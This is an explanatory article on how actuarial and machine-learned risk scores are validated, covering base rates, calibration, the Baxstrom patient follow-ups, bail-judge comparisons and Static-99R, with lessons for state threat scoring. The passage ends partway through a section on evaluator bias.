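# What validation failures in actuarial risk tools reveal about state AI threat scoring

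## What a risk score claims and how it is validated

A risk instrument is a fixed set of questions about a person and a rule that turns the answers into a score or category. Judges consult these instruments when choosing between prison and a community sentence, parole boards when considering a release, and forensic hospitals when planning a discharge. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of instruments at more than 400.

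Security and border agencies now score people in a similar way, often people with no criminal record. A threat score is a number, rank or flag that a state system gives a person to mark them as a possible danger to others or to national security. Some agencies use machine learning to produce it. Like the parole score, it rests on the claim that people with certain characteristics later do a certain thing more often than other people do. Researchers have tested that claim on offenders and psychiatric patients over several decades, so their results can help show what can go wrong when a state applies it to other groups.

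### From a word to a number

"Danger" can't be counted directly, so the designer of a risk instrument first picks a target outcome, the event that the score should predict, such as a violent offence. Many violent offences are never recorded, so the designer also needs a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the target, such as a conviction or an arrest (which depends on where the police are looking as well as on what people do). The designer also sets a follow-up period, because in almost any group more people will have a recorded offence after ten years than after one. The inputs might be age, past convictions, drug use and other information the designer can obtain. Each input gets a weight, the weighted answers add up to a score, and one or more cut-offs divide the scores into bands with names like "low" and "high".

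Researchers make these choices differently even for a single instrument. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is a questionnaire about a person's criminal record, work, family, drug use and attitudes. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) collected seven studies of it. Depending on the study, reoffending meant an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison, and the follow-up period ranged from twelve months to five years. Among the LSI-R studies that Weber and colleagues pooled, one set the cut-off for high risk at 19 points, another at 23 and another at 28, so a person with 25 points would be high-risk in the first two studies but not the third.

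In psychiatry the proxy is usually a court or police record. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviews 50 studies that followed patients after discharge. In 47 of them the researchers measured violence by new criminal offences, and in 28 they required a new conviction. If a patient hits a relative and the relative never calls the police, such a study counts the patient as non-violent.

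### Who or what sets the rule

An actuarial instrument estimates risk using a rule derived from statistics on past cases. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), built from data on Canadian prisoners and psychiatric inpatients, is a standard example. The assessor adds up weighted items and looks up the total in a table of probabilities of violent reoffending. The assessor's impression of the person does not change the result.

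Structured professional judgement leaves the final risk rating to the professional. With the HCR-20, a clinician rates twenty historical, clinical and risk-management factors, then decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

A machine-learned score is based on statistics about past cases, and an algorithm chooses the inputs, weights and combinations that best fit the data. The resulting rule may use hundreds of inputs and be too long for anyone to work through by hand.

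Statistical tools have generally predicted better than the unaided judgement they usually replace. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024), a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements, included only direct comparisons and found that the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. Fazel and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between actuarial instruments and structured professional judgement. But a tool can be more accurate than an unaided clinician and still predict poorly, so its own accuracy has to be measured.

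### Ranking people and getting the rate right

*Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013) divides predictive validity into two parts. Discrimination is how well an instrument separates people who go on to be violent from those who do not. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates, so about 20 in every 100 people scored at 20 per cent should go on to be violent. An instrument can do well on one and badly on the other, as an invented example shows. An agency scores 1,000 people, follows them for two years and counts who reoffends.

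| Group | People | Predicted probability | Reoffended | Prediction after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 50% | 100 | 25% |
| Middle | 300 | 20% | 60 | 10% |
| Low | 500 | 8% | 40 | 4% |

In all, 200 people reoffended, so the base rate (the share of the scored population in which the outcome occurs) is 20 per cent. The original predictions are perfectly calibrated because the observed rate in each group equals the predicted rate.

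The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks people no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. In the example, 200 reoffenders and 800 non-reoffenders make 160,000 pairs. The reoffender scores higher in 97,600 pairs and the two tie in 42,800, so the AUC is (97,600 + 21,400) / 160,000, or 0.74.

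The last column shows every prediction halved. The ranking is unchanged, so every pair comes out as before and the AUC is still 0.74. But the predictions are now poorly calibrated, because they add up to 100 reoffenders when 200 people reoffended. A judge who reads "25 per cent" in a file is looking at someone from a group in which half reoffended. Researchers often express this as the ratio of expected to observed cases, the E/O ratio, which should be 1 and is 0.5 here. Outsiders could not detect the mistake if the agency published only the AUC.

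Many decisions also need a cut-off. Suppose the agency flags the whole high group:

- Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the agency flags: 100 of 200, or 50 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags: 100 of 800, or 12.5 per cent.
- The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second. Here it is 4, so a flag falls four times as often on people who will reoffend as on people who will not.
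- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who in fact reoffend: 100 of 200, or 50 per cent.

PPV depends heavily on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the agency applied the same flag, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, to a population in which 2 per cent reoffend, the PPV would drop from 50 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. This is why rare violence is so hard to predict precisely.

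Weber and colleagues calculated how the base rate affects the share of people above the VRAG's cut-off who would reoffend violently. In the sample used to develop the tool, 31 per cent of people reoffended violently. The more recent national figures that Weber and colleagues found were 13 per cent in Austria over four years and 21 per cent in Germany over six. They pooled seven studies, which gave a sensitivity of about 62 per cent and a false positive rate of about 30 per cent. With those values, 48 per cent of the people above the cut-off would reoffend at the developers' base rate, 35 per cent at the German rate and 23 per cent at the Austrian rate. At the Austrian rate, a state that detained everyone above the cut-off would hold more than four people for each one who would otherwise have a new violent conviction. Singh calls that figure the "number needed to detain" and adds that whether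 it is acceptable is a moral question, which statistics cannot answer. Singh also warns that sensitivity tends to shift with the base rate, so calculations that hold it fixed are approximations.

Some specialists would not calculate PPV for a risk scale. According to the *Primer on Risk Assessment and the Statistics Used to Evaluate Its Accuracy*, risk is a matter of degree, and statistics for yes-or-no diagnoses are inappropriate for a forecast. That seems fair when a probation officer uses a scale to divide visits among a caseload. But an agency that stops or detains everyone above a cutoff score has turned the forecast into a yes-or-no decision, and PPV describes the result of that decision.

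### What a validation study does

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Validation*, a guide from the US Justice Department, describes the simplest validation design. A developer has records of 1,000 past defendants, including what they did afterwards. The developer builds the rule on a random 500 and tests it on the other 500, because a rule nearly always looks accurate on the cases used to build it. Both halves still come from the same courts and years, so a good result is only weak evidence that the rule works elsewhere. An agency that adopts an instrument from elsewhere therefore needs local validation, which tests the instrument on the agency's own population, with its own definitions and in the period when it uses the instrument. The agency must score people in its own population, wait out the follow-up period and compare the scores with who reoffended.

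The example of 1,000 people shows why the original result may not hold for a different population. If a prison used the same instrument, with the same weights, but received nobody from the low group, the AUC among the remaining 500 people would fall from 0.74 to 0.67, because it is harder to rank people who are more alike. Howard (2017), in *The Effect of Sample Heterogeneity and Risk Categorization*, examined this problem using the risk distributions of 224,771 convicted offenders in England and Wales, and questioned the common assumption that researchers can readily compare AUCs between instruments and studies.

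An instrument is valid for a particular use, with its own population, outcome, follow-up period and cut-off. Saying "the VRAG is valid" leaves out most of that. This matters in practice because researchers rarely repeat the original conditions. Weber and colleagues compared 102 studies of four instruments with the developers' original samples. Only 16 studies matched on age and sex, original offence, type and legal definition of reoffending, and length of follow-up.

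The distance is greater still for people who have never been through the justice system. Columbia Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, a summary of research by Seth Prins, points out that the evidence for tools of the LSI-R type comes entirely from people already deep in that system. By this account, using the same tools on people without such contact would be inappropriate. Most travellers scored by a border agency with such a tool would fall into that group.

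### The evidence on eleven sentencing tools

Fazel and colleagues searched for validation studies, up to February 2021, of 11 tools widely used in sentencing. They found 36 studies with 597,665 participants. That total makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 289,007 of the participants come from two studies of OASys, the assessment system for offenders in England and Wales. Only their own developers had validated OASys and Ohio's tool, and the search found no eligible validation study for two other tools. The independent studies numbered 27, with 177,711 participants.

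Fazel and colleagues based their main result on the 16 independent studies with more than 500 participants, where AUCs ran from 0.57 to 0.75. This means that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender between 57 and 75 times in 100, counting ties as half, which is clearly better than chance. AUCs for the LSI-R, the tool with the most studies, ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. Smaller studies tended to give higher figures, most visibly for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending.

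Researchers reported calibration in only two of the 36 studies, both of Static-99, with E/O ratios of 1.90 and 1.30. In the first, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as the follow-up found. The second ratio's confidence interval, 0.87 to 1.96, was too wide to rule out good calibration. Most of the 36 studies also lacked false positive and false negative rates, although a false positive at sentencing can mean a longer prison term.

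The outcome data were also weak. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias, using PROBAST, a checklist written for medicine. In ten of the 16, researchers had followed only people who stayed in the same state or region, so someone who reoffended after moving away could count as not having reoffended. The ratings may be somewhat harsh, since Fazel and colleagues concede that PROBAST's threshold may not suit studies of crime.

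Later reviews have reached broadly similar conclusions. Weber and colleagues found median AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71 for the four instruments they reviewed, and most researchers had again not published enough information to calculate error rates. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the evidence does not support routine use of most police tools, although it found some newer, large-scale tools with stronger performance and more transparent reporting.

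### Developers who test their own tools

Fazel and colleagues also found that AUCs tended to be higher in studies that a tool's developers had co-written. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, had already measured this gap across nine common instruments, using 83 studies and 30,165 participants. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person who offended had received a raised-risk rating, divided by the same odds for a person who did not offend. The flag in the example above has a ratio of 7. The ratio was 6.22 in studies where a tool's designers had taken part and 3.08 in independent studies.

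Developers stand to gain from good results through manual sales, training fees, expert witness work and professional standing. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies in which a designer or translator of the tool was an author, and none disclosed this in a conflict-of-interest statement.

The size of the effect remains uncertain. Two earlier reviews found no difference. Developers of the VRAG wrote one, and the other was part of a thesis supervised by developers of other well-known tools. Singh and colleagues object that neither review included a formal significance test. The gap also looks smaller on the AUC scale. In *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*, Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024) pooled estimates for seven tools and got an AUC of 0.67, which fell to 0.64 when they excluded estimates with tool developers among the authors.

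*Significantly off target* (McGuire, Seto and colleagues, 2025) objects to excluding developers' studies in advance. It argues that researchers must demonstrate bias before they exclude a study, and that developers may get better results because they do the work more carefully. It adds that independent reviewers can have loyalties of their own. The 2022 sentencing review gives that last point some support, because it presents OxRec, a tool from Fazel's own group, as an example of better quality. Singh and colleagues did test for the effect, but only 12 of their 104 samples came from designers' research, so either bias or more careful work could explain it. The explanation hardly matters to an agency that is about to buy a tool. If the developers' advantage comes from unusually careful scoring, a busy probation office will probably not match it, and the independent figure is still the one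 to plan with.

### Conclusions that outrun the statistics

Prins and Reich (2021), in *Criminogenic risk assessment*, examined 39 meta-analyses and systematic reviews of tools that predict reoffending and found that the reviewers' conclusions often did not match the evidence. They judged the statistics behind the tools' reputation inappropriate, and the conclusions inconsistent and often overstated.

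They also object to three inferences that no measure of accuracy could support. First, researchers confuse criminalisation with criminality when they treat a record of what police and courts did as a record of how a person behaves. Second, researchers treat predictors as explanations. Unemployment, for instance, may predict rearrest partly because a criminal record both makes it harder to get work and draws police attention, in which case unemployment would be a poor guide to why anyone offends. Third, researchers assume that changing a predictor will change the outcome. A job programme might lower the risk of rearrest, but the fact that unemployment predicts rearrest is not evidence that it will.

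The closest thing to a reply comes from a related dispute over the Risk-Need-Responsivity model, a widely used approach to rehabilitation. The model gives the most intensive help to the people at highest risk and targets changeable factors linked to crime, such as drug use. In their 2024 review, Fazel and colleagues called the evidence for the model inconsistent and mostly poor, and they too criticised the confusion of prediction with causation. McGuire and colleagues answered that all 32 odds ratios in the review favoured the model, and that 24 had confidence intervals that excluded 1, the value for no effect. They also cited a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which cognitive-behavioural programmes were associated with a 25 per cent fall in reoffending. *Risk, Need, and Responsivity (RNR) Works* (2026) continued the exchange by responding to a shorter version of the review.

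McGuire and colleagues, who defend the model, come close to Prins and Reich on one point. They object that an AUC cannot test whether treating a person's needs reduces crime, because it contains no information about what happens when those needs change. They are right, and the same limit applies to anyone who cites a good AUC as a reason to treat, supervise or detain. To learn whether an intervention works, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, ideally by random allocation. McGuire and colleagues call the share of randomised trials in this field "disappointingly low".

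## The Baxstrom patients and the test that detention prevents

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence for assault ended in December 1961, but New York kept him in Dannemora, a Department of Correction hospital for mentally ill convicts. The state had moved him there after a prison physician certified him as insane, and state psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by withholding the jury review available to everyone else facing civil commitment in the state. A jury then found no grounds for keeping him in hospital. He left in May 1966 and died the next month during epileptic seizures.

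Within weeks, the ruling led New York to begin moving 967 patients from Dannemora and Matteawan, its two hospitals for the criminally insane, to 18 civil hospitals. Monahan (1978) reports in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that the civil hospitals set up secure wards and gave their staff judo training. By holding these patients back, psychiatrists had in effect predicted that they were too dangerous for civil hospitals, and the transfers let researchers test that prediction.

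### The New York follow-up

*Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (Steadman, 1973) describes the check, which began in 1970. Researchers collected hospital, arrest and conviction records for all 967 patients. There was too much material to code in full, so they took detailed data on all 47 women and a random sample of 199 men, 246 people in total.

Four and a half years after the transfers, half of the patients were still in civil hospitals, a third were living in the community and 14 per cent had died. Only 26 of the 967 had ever gone back to a hospital for the criminally insane. In the first four years, 20 per cent had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. The 121 sampled patients who spent time in the community were there for an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine. According to Monahan, only one conviction was for a violent act.

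The nearest available comparison is with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the previous two years. Only 6 per cent of them had a recorded assault, against 20 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. Among those later released, police rearrested 12 per cent of the approved patients and 17 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. So the psychiatrists had not been choosing at random. But age may account for much of the difference, because the approved men were on average ten years older than the Baxstrom men. The approved patients also died at a much higher rate, which left them less time to assault anyone.

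Steadman criticised the number of people detained. Psychiatrists had kept many patients who were not dangerous in order to avoid releasing the few who were. Their ranking of patients by risk had some value, but it implied far too high a rate of violence.

### The Pennsylvania follow-up

Patients at Farview State Hospital, Pennsylvania's maximum-security hospital for the criminally insane, brought a class suit of their own. In *Dixon v. Attorney General of Commonwealth of Pa* (1971), a federal district court struck down the procedure the state had used to commit them, and 586 patients left. Farview had held them for an average of fourteen years because clinicians predicted that they would be violent. Thornberry and Jacoby traced them through hospital and police records and interviews in *The criminally insane* (1979).

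An earlier report by Thornberry and Jacoby, which Monahan reviews, covered 438 of the released patients. Within four years, 14 per cent of them had injured or tried to injure someone, as far as the researchers could discover. *A Base Expectancy Model for Forensic Release Decisions* (Cohen, McEwen and colleagues, 1986) reports that police rearrested 24 per cent of them for some offence. The former Farview patients adjusted to life outside about as well as mental patients with no criminal history.

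Thornberry and Jacoby attribute the excess of false alarms to what they call "political prediction". A clinician who releases a patient who then attacks someone endangers the public, the hospital's reputation and the clinician's career, but one who detains a harmless patient risks very little, since nobody is likely to find out that the patient was harmless.

### How far the two follow-ups go

Neither group resembled the people courts were sending to such hospitals by the 1970s. The Baxstrom patients were in their late forties on average and had spent fourteen years in institutions. Many may have been dangerous when they arrived and become less so through treatment or ageing. The follow-ups therefore test the claim that these patients still needed maximum security when the courts intervened. They provide little evidence about whether the original commitments were mistaken.

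Even that claim was only implicit. No psychiatrist had written down each of the 967 patients' probability of committing a defined act within a defined period. Half of the New York patients never left hospital during the study, so their behaviour in the community is unknown. Steadman offers some reassurance, having found that the civil hospitals released patients who had assaulted someone almost as often as patients who had not. Release depended more on whether the patient had someone outside who would take an interest in them.

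The records also missed violence that victims never reported, and police sometimes took a violent person to hospital instead of making an arrest. For these reasons, Monahan warned that many of the people counted as "false positives" in such research might be committing violent crimes regularly.

Steadman and a colleague, Joseph Cocozza, dealt with the problem of age in a further study. They followed 257 defendants, around thirty years old on average, whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial on felony charges in 1971 and 1972. Two psychiatrists examined each defendant, and the psychiatrists predicted that 60 per cent would be dangerous. Police rearrested 14 per cent of the "dangerous" group for a violent offence after their release, and 16 per cent of the others. Monahan thought these figures could be interpreted in other ways, but on their face the psychiatrists had done no better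 than chance.

Clinicians did better in a ten-year study of almost 600 offenders by Kozol and colleagues, in which at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each person. Over five years in the community, 34.7 per cent of the people the team had called dangerous committed a serious assault, against 8 per cent of the rest. The team was still wrong about two of every three people it labelled dangerous. Across the eight studies that Monahan reviewed, between 54 and 99 per cent of the people predicted to be violent had no such act on record. The lowest figure came from a study that counted any new offence.

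### Statistical rules as the alternative

Statistical formulas already offered an alternative to poor clinical prediction. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same facts.

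Extra information can also make clinicians' predictions worse. Monahan's *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades from either four facts or the same four plus eighteen more. With the additional facts, they were less accurate but more confident.

The early statistical work on violence was not impressive, however. Researchers in California built a scale that picked out a small group of parolees who were three times as likely as parolees in general to commit a violent act. But violence was so rare that 86 per cent of that group did not commit one.

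Cocozza and Steadman faced the same problem with the Baxstrom data. They scored each patient's criminal record from 0 to 15 and combined the score with age. Their analysis covered 98 patients released into the community. They counted violence against people whether it led to an arrest or a return to hospital, and found 14 violent patients. Counting only arrests would have missed half of them.

| Group | Patients | Violent | Share violent |
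|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a record score of 5 or more | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| Everyone else | 62 | 3 | 5% |

This rule has a sensitivity of 79 per cent (11 of 14) and a false positive rate of 30 per cent (25 of 84), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Cocozza and Steadman found the rule in the same data on which they tested it. Even so, using it would have produced 28 mistakes: 25 harmless patients flagged and 3 violent ones missed. Predicting that nobody would be violent would have produced only 14. But this comparison treats a needless detention and a missed assault as equally bad. Few people would agree, whichever they think is worse, so the number of mistakes cannot settle what a hospital should do.

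In 1981 Monahan described the statistical studies as ranging from much less accurate than the clinical ones to much more accurate, depending on how researchers defined violence. The evidence has since become clearer, and the tools were more accurate than clinical judgement in the 2024 meta-analysis of direct comparisons. Monahan defended keeping some clinical judgement on narrower grounds: a clinician may notice a rare circumstance that no formula includes, and nobody had collected statistics for many short-term emergencies.

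### Why a detained person has no outcome

Both kinds of prediction share a problem that better statistics do not solve. When a state detains someone as dangerous and no attack follows, the label may have been wrong or detention may have prevented the attack, and the record looks the same either way. Monahan lists this lack of feedback first among the possible causes of overprediction.

Let Y be 1 if a person would commit the target act if free, and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if the state detains the person, and 0 if it releases them. Officials can observe Y only when D = 0, and D depends on the prediction. An auditor wants the positive predictive value of the flag, P(Y = 1 | flag), but can estimate only P(Y = 1 | flag, D = 0) from the records. The two are equal if release is unrelated to Y among flagged people. Usually it is related, because officials release the flagged people who seem safest.

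Suppose that the state releases a share r of flagged people and that a share p of those go on to offend. Let q be the share of the detained who would have offended. Then:

PPV = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Nobody can observe q, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people and releases 200, of whom 40 offend. The PPV calculated from those released is 20 per cent. The true figure could be as low as 4 per cent, if none of the 800 detained people would have offended, or as high as 84 per cent, if all of them would have. Flagging 100,000 people in the same way would not narrow that range. If the agency releases nobody, r is zero and the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

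The Baxstrom ruling was informative because it meant that patients' transfers no longer depended on predictions about them. Legal accidents occasionally have the same effect. California can keep people detained after their prison terms end if it classes them as sexually violent predators. According to the magazine Reason, Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at the state's Atascadero hospital, tracked 93 people with that classification who had been released on technical grounds. Police rearrested six of them for an alleged sexual crime in about five years. Arrests miss many sexual offences, but Padilla could not have measured this rearrest rate if the 93 had stayed in detention.

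Missing outcomes also make it harder to compare tools with clinicians. If a clinician's opinion decided who stayed in detention, most of the people the clinician rated as dangerous are missing from the follow-up. The clinician's ratings of the people who were released vary less, so they will tend to rank this group less accurately than they would have ranked everyone. The effect is smaller for a tool that played no part in the decision. Some of the tools' measured advantage in studies of this design could therefore be an artefact, though not where researchers collected judgements that had no influence on release.

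The same gap affects the records developers use to build new scores. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a deployed prediction system is a policy intervention, because it changes what officials do and so what happens to people. Accuracy on old records, which reflect earlier officials' decisions, does not show that the system will improve anything.

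### Learning from strict and lenient judges

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes where cases are assigned to officials at random. Bail hearings in New York City come close to this. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, some judges release many more people than others, and defendants do not choose their judge.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used these differences to compare judges with an algorithm. Their main outcome was failure to appear in court. The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases:

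1. The lenient judge releases 80 defendants, of whom 12 miss court. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. Because chance allocated the cases, the two groups of 100 should be similar.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 80 released defendants by predicted risk, and the researchers remove the 20 with the highest predictions. That leaves 60, the same number as the strict judge released.
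3. The researchers count how many of those 60 missed court. They can do so because the lenient judge released every one of them. If the answer is 3, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

This comparison does not require guessing how the people jailed by the lenient judge would have behaved, so it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released some of them. To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm choose among all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes for the jailed, using released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could cut failures by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures. Those larger figures also assume that judges did not see signs in court, missing from the files, that the jailed defendants were riskier.

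In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the same kind of variation to estimate the average risk of all defendants, including those who were jailed. In the invented example, 10 per cent of released defendants miss court when a judge releases 60 per cent, and 15 per cent miss court when a judge releases 80 per cent. If the trend continues in a straight line, 20 of every 100 defendants would miss court at 100 per cent release. The lenient judge's released group accounts for 12 of these, which leaves 8 among the 20 defendants whom that judge jailed. This gives an estimate of 40 per cent for q, although nobody released those 20 people.

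Arnold, Dobbie and Hull made such estimates separately for white and Black defendants in New York City to compare how judges treated people of equal risk. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained after that adjustment.

Both methods require cases to be assigned nearly at random. The extrapolation also depends on judges affecting the outcome only by releasing or jailing people. If lenient judges also sent more reminders about court dates, the estimate would combine the effect of the reminders with the effect of release. The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the extrapolation then goes only slightly beyond the observed release rates. It is also an average for a group, so it cannot show whether the label was right for any particular detained person.

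A border or security agency would have trouble meeting these conditions, because it would need officers who differ in strictness, randomly assigned cases, and an outcome common enough to count. If every officer stops everyone above the cut-off, no lenient officer's decisions can supply the missing cases. The agency could instead let a random share of flagged people through, or hide the scores from officers for a trial period and then follow the people they did not stop. The hidden trial would still miss anyone officers detained for other reasons.

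## Static-99R and predicted rates that change between samples and over time

Most men convicted of sexual offences eventually leave prison, so researchers can study their outcomes, which is impossible when a state detains everyone it considers dangerous. Evaluators in many countries score these men on Static-99R, an actuarial instrument for estimating the risk of another sexual offence. *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R* (Helmus and Thornton, 2015) describes its predecessor, Static-99, as the most studied actuarial tool for this purpose. Research shows that Static-99R ranks men about equally well in most places, but the share of men with a given score who reoffend differs widely from one sample to another.

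### Ten items and two tables

Static-99R predicts a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) reports that researchers had data only on convictions, not charges, for roughly half of the samples used to calculate the predicted rates.

Eight of the ten items score 0 or 1. A man gets a point for each of these facts:

- he has never lived with a partner for two years
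- he has a conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current sexual offence
- he has an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence
- he has four or more earlier sentencing dates
- he has a conviction for a sexual offence without contact, such as exhibitionism
- he has had a victim who was not a relative
- he has had a victim who was a stranger
- he has had a male victim

Earlier sexual offences add 0 to 3 points. Age at release adds 1 point for the youngest men and subtracts 3 for the oldest. The developers introduced these age weights in 2009 because the original tool overestimated risk in older men, as Helmus, Thornton and colleagues (2011) explain in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders*.

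A hypothetical man leaves prison at 30 (1 point). He has never lived with a partner for two years (1) and has one earlier conviction for a sexual offence (1). His victim was an acquaintance (1), so his total is 4. If he had the same history but left prison at 65, his total would be 0.

The evaluator then looks up the total in Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*. A score of 4 means "above average risk". About 74 per cent of men in ordinary correctional samples score lower, and men with a 4 reoffend at nearly twice the rate of men with the median score of 2. For a probability, the evaluator has to choose between two reference groups:

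| Predicted sexual reoffending for a score of 4 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine samples | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| High-risk, high-need samples | 17.3% | 27.3% | 32.2% |

The routine samples are roughly a cross-section of men in a correctional system. Officials had already picked out the men in the high-risk samples as unusually risky or in need of treatment.

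### Stable ranking, unstable rates

Static-99R has two tables of predicted rates because a single table did not fit all the samples. *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples with 8,106 men. It found that the tool ranked men very consistently across samples, with an AUC of about 0.70, but that the predicted rate for a given score varied widely. For a score of 2, it was 3 per cent in some samples and 20 per cent in others.

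The statistical model behind the tables shows how both findings can be true:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (score − 2)

Here p is the probability of reoffending, a sets the rate for men with the median score of 2, and b sets how steeply risk rises with each point. In the routine five-year table, each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.45. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R* summarises Lee and Hanson's estimates of a and b in 12 routine samples. Across those samples, a differed significantly, but b differed no more than would be expected by chance.

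Changing *a* does not change anyone's rank, but it can greatly change the predicted rate. Suppose the rate for a score of 2 is 3 per cent in one prison system and 20 per cent in another, and each additional point has the same effect in both. The man with a score of 4 would have a predicted rate of about 6 per cent in the first system and 34 per cent in the second.

Researchers can only partly explain the differences. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) reports that the year of release, the type of offence and the definition of reoffending did not meaningfully account for them. The leading explanation is that men with equal scores differ in changeable risk factors that Static-99R leaves out. Rates also differ by country. *Testing the Static-99R as a risk screen* (Sandbukt, 2020) followed 858 men released from Norwegian prisons and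 found that 3.4 per cent had reoffended sexually after about six years, compared with about 7 per cent after five years in the routine samples behind the current table.

### When the law asks for a probability

Ranking people by risk is enough for allocating treatment places, but civil commitment, which lets a state detain someone after a prison sentence ends, often requires an estimate of how likely that person is to reoffend. By 2015, 20 US states and the District of Columbia had civil commitment laws for sexual offending. Most of these laws refer to an absolute level of risk, such as "likely" to reoffend, and Washington state requires a probability above 50 per cent. Helmus finds it ironic that such a severe decision depends on the predicted reoffending rate, which is the least reliable number a risk scale provides.

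The choice of table can determine whether a man's predicted rate is above the legal threshold. For a score of 7, which about 4 in 100 men in routine samples reach or exceed, the predicted rate is 24 per cent over five years in the routine table and 51 per cent over twenty years in the high-risk table. No published rate in the routine five-year table reaches 50 per cent.

In their workbook, Helmus and colleagues recommend the routine table for most cases. An evaluator who wants to use the high-risk table should first use a second instrument to measure the risk factors that Static-99R omits. In one of the workbook's examples, a man scores 30 on a scale of changeable risk factors. The average in high-risk samples is 27.2, so the evaluator uses the high-risk table. Lee and Hanson advise evaluators not to use that table unless they have a strong justification.

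*What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* (Hanson, Thornton and colleagues, 2016) found that the choice of table matters most for low and middling scores. For a score of 2, the five-year rates are now 4.6 and 11.3 per cent, while for a score of 10 they are almost equal. The high-risk table is also based on much less data, with 860 men at five years, of whom 164 reoffended, and only 350 men at ten years. When the developers dropped one large sample from this group, the margins of error grew. *The 2015 Static-99R* published rival tables that kept the sample.

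Under a commitment law, a court may need the lifetime probability that a man will commit a predatory act of sexual violence, whether or not he is caught, but both tables predict detected sexual offences of any kind, including those without contact. Victims report perhaps one sexual crime in ten, but that does not mean that ten times as many men reoffend as are caught, because a man who offends repeatedly has many chances of being caught. If each offence has a 10 per cent chance of detection, a man who commits ten has a 65 per cent chance of being detected at least once. Helmus describes models by Scurich and John in which an observed five-year rate of 15 per cent could correspond to a true rate from 19 to 82 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Helmus doubts the higher figures but accepts that nobody knows the true rate.

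### Evaluators who favour the side that hired them

In US commitment hearings, each side can hire its own expert. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (2015), a survey of 109 evaluators, found that those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to report figures suggesting the highest risk, such as ten-year rates and rates from the high-risk table. State agency evaluators' reporting practices were more like those of prosecution experts than those of defence experts.

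The survey cannot show whether working for one side changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues separated the two explanations with an experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. This deception removed the lawyers' selection of experts, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains.

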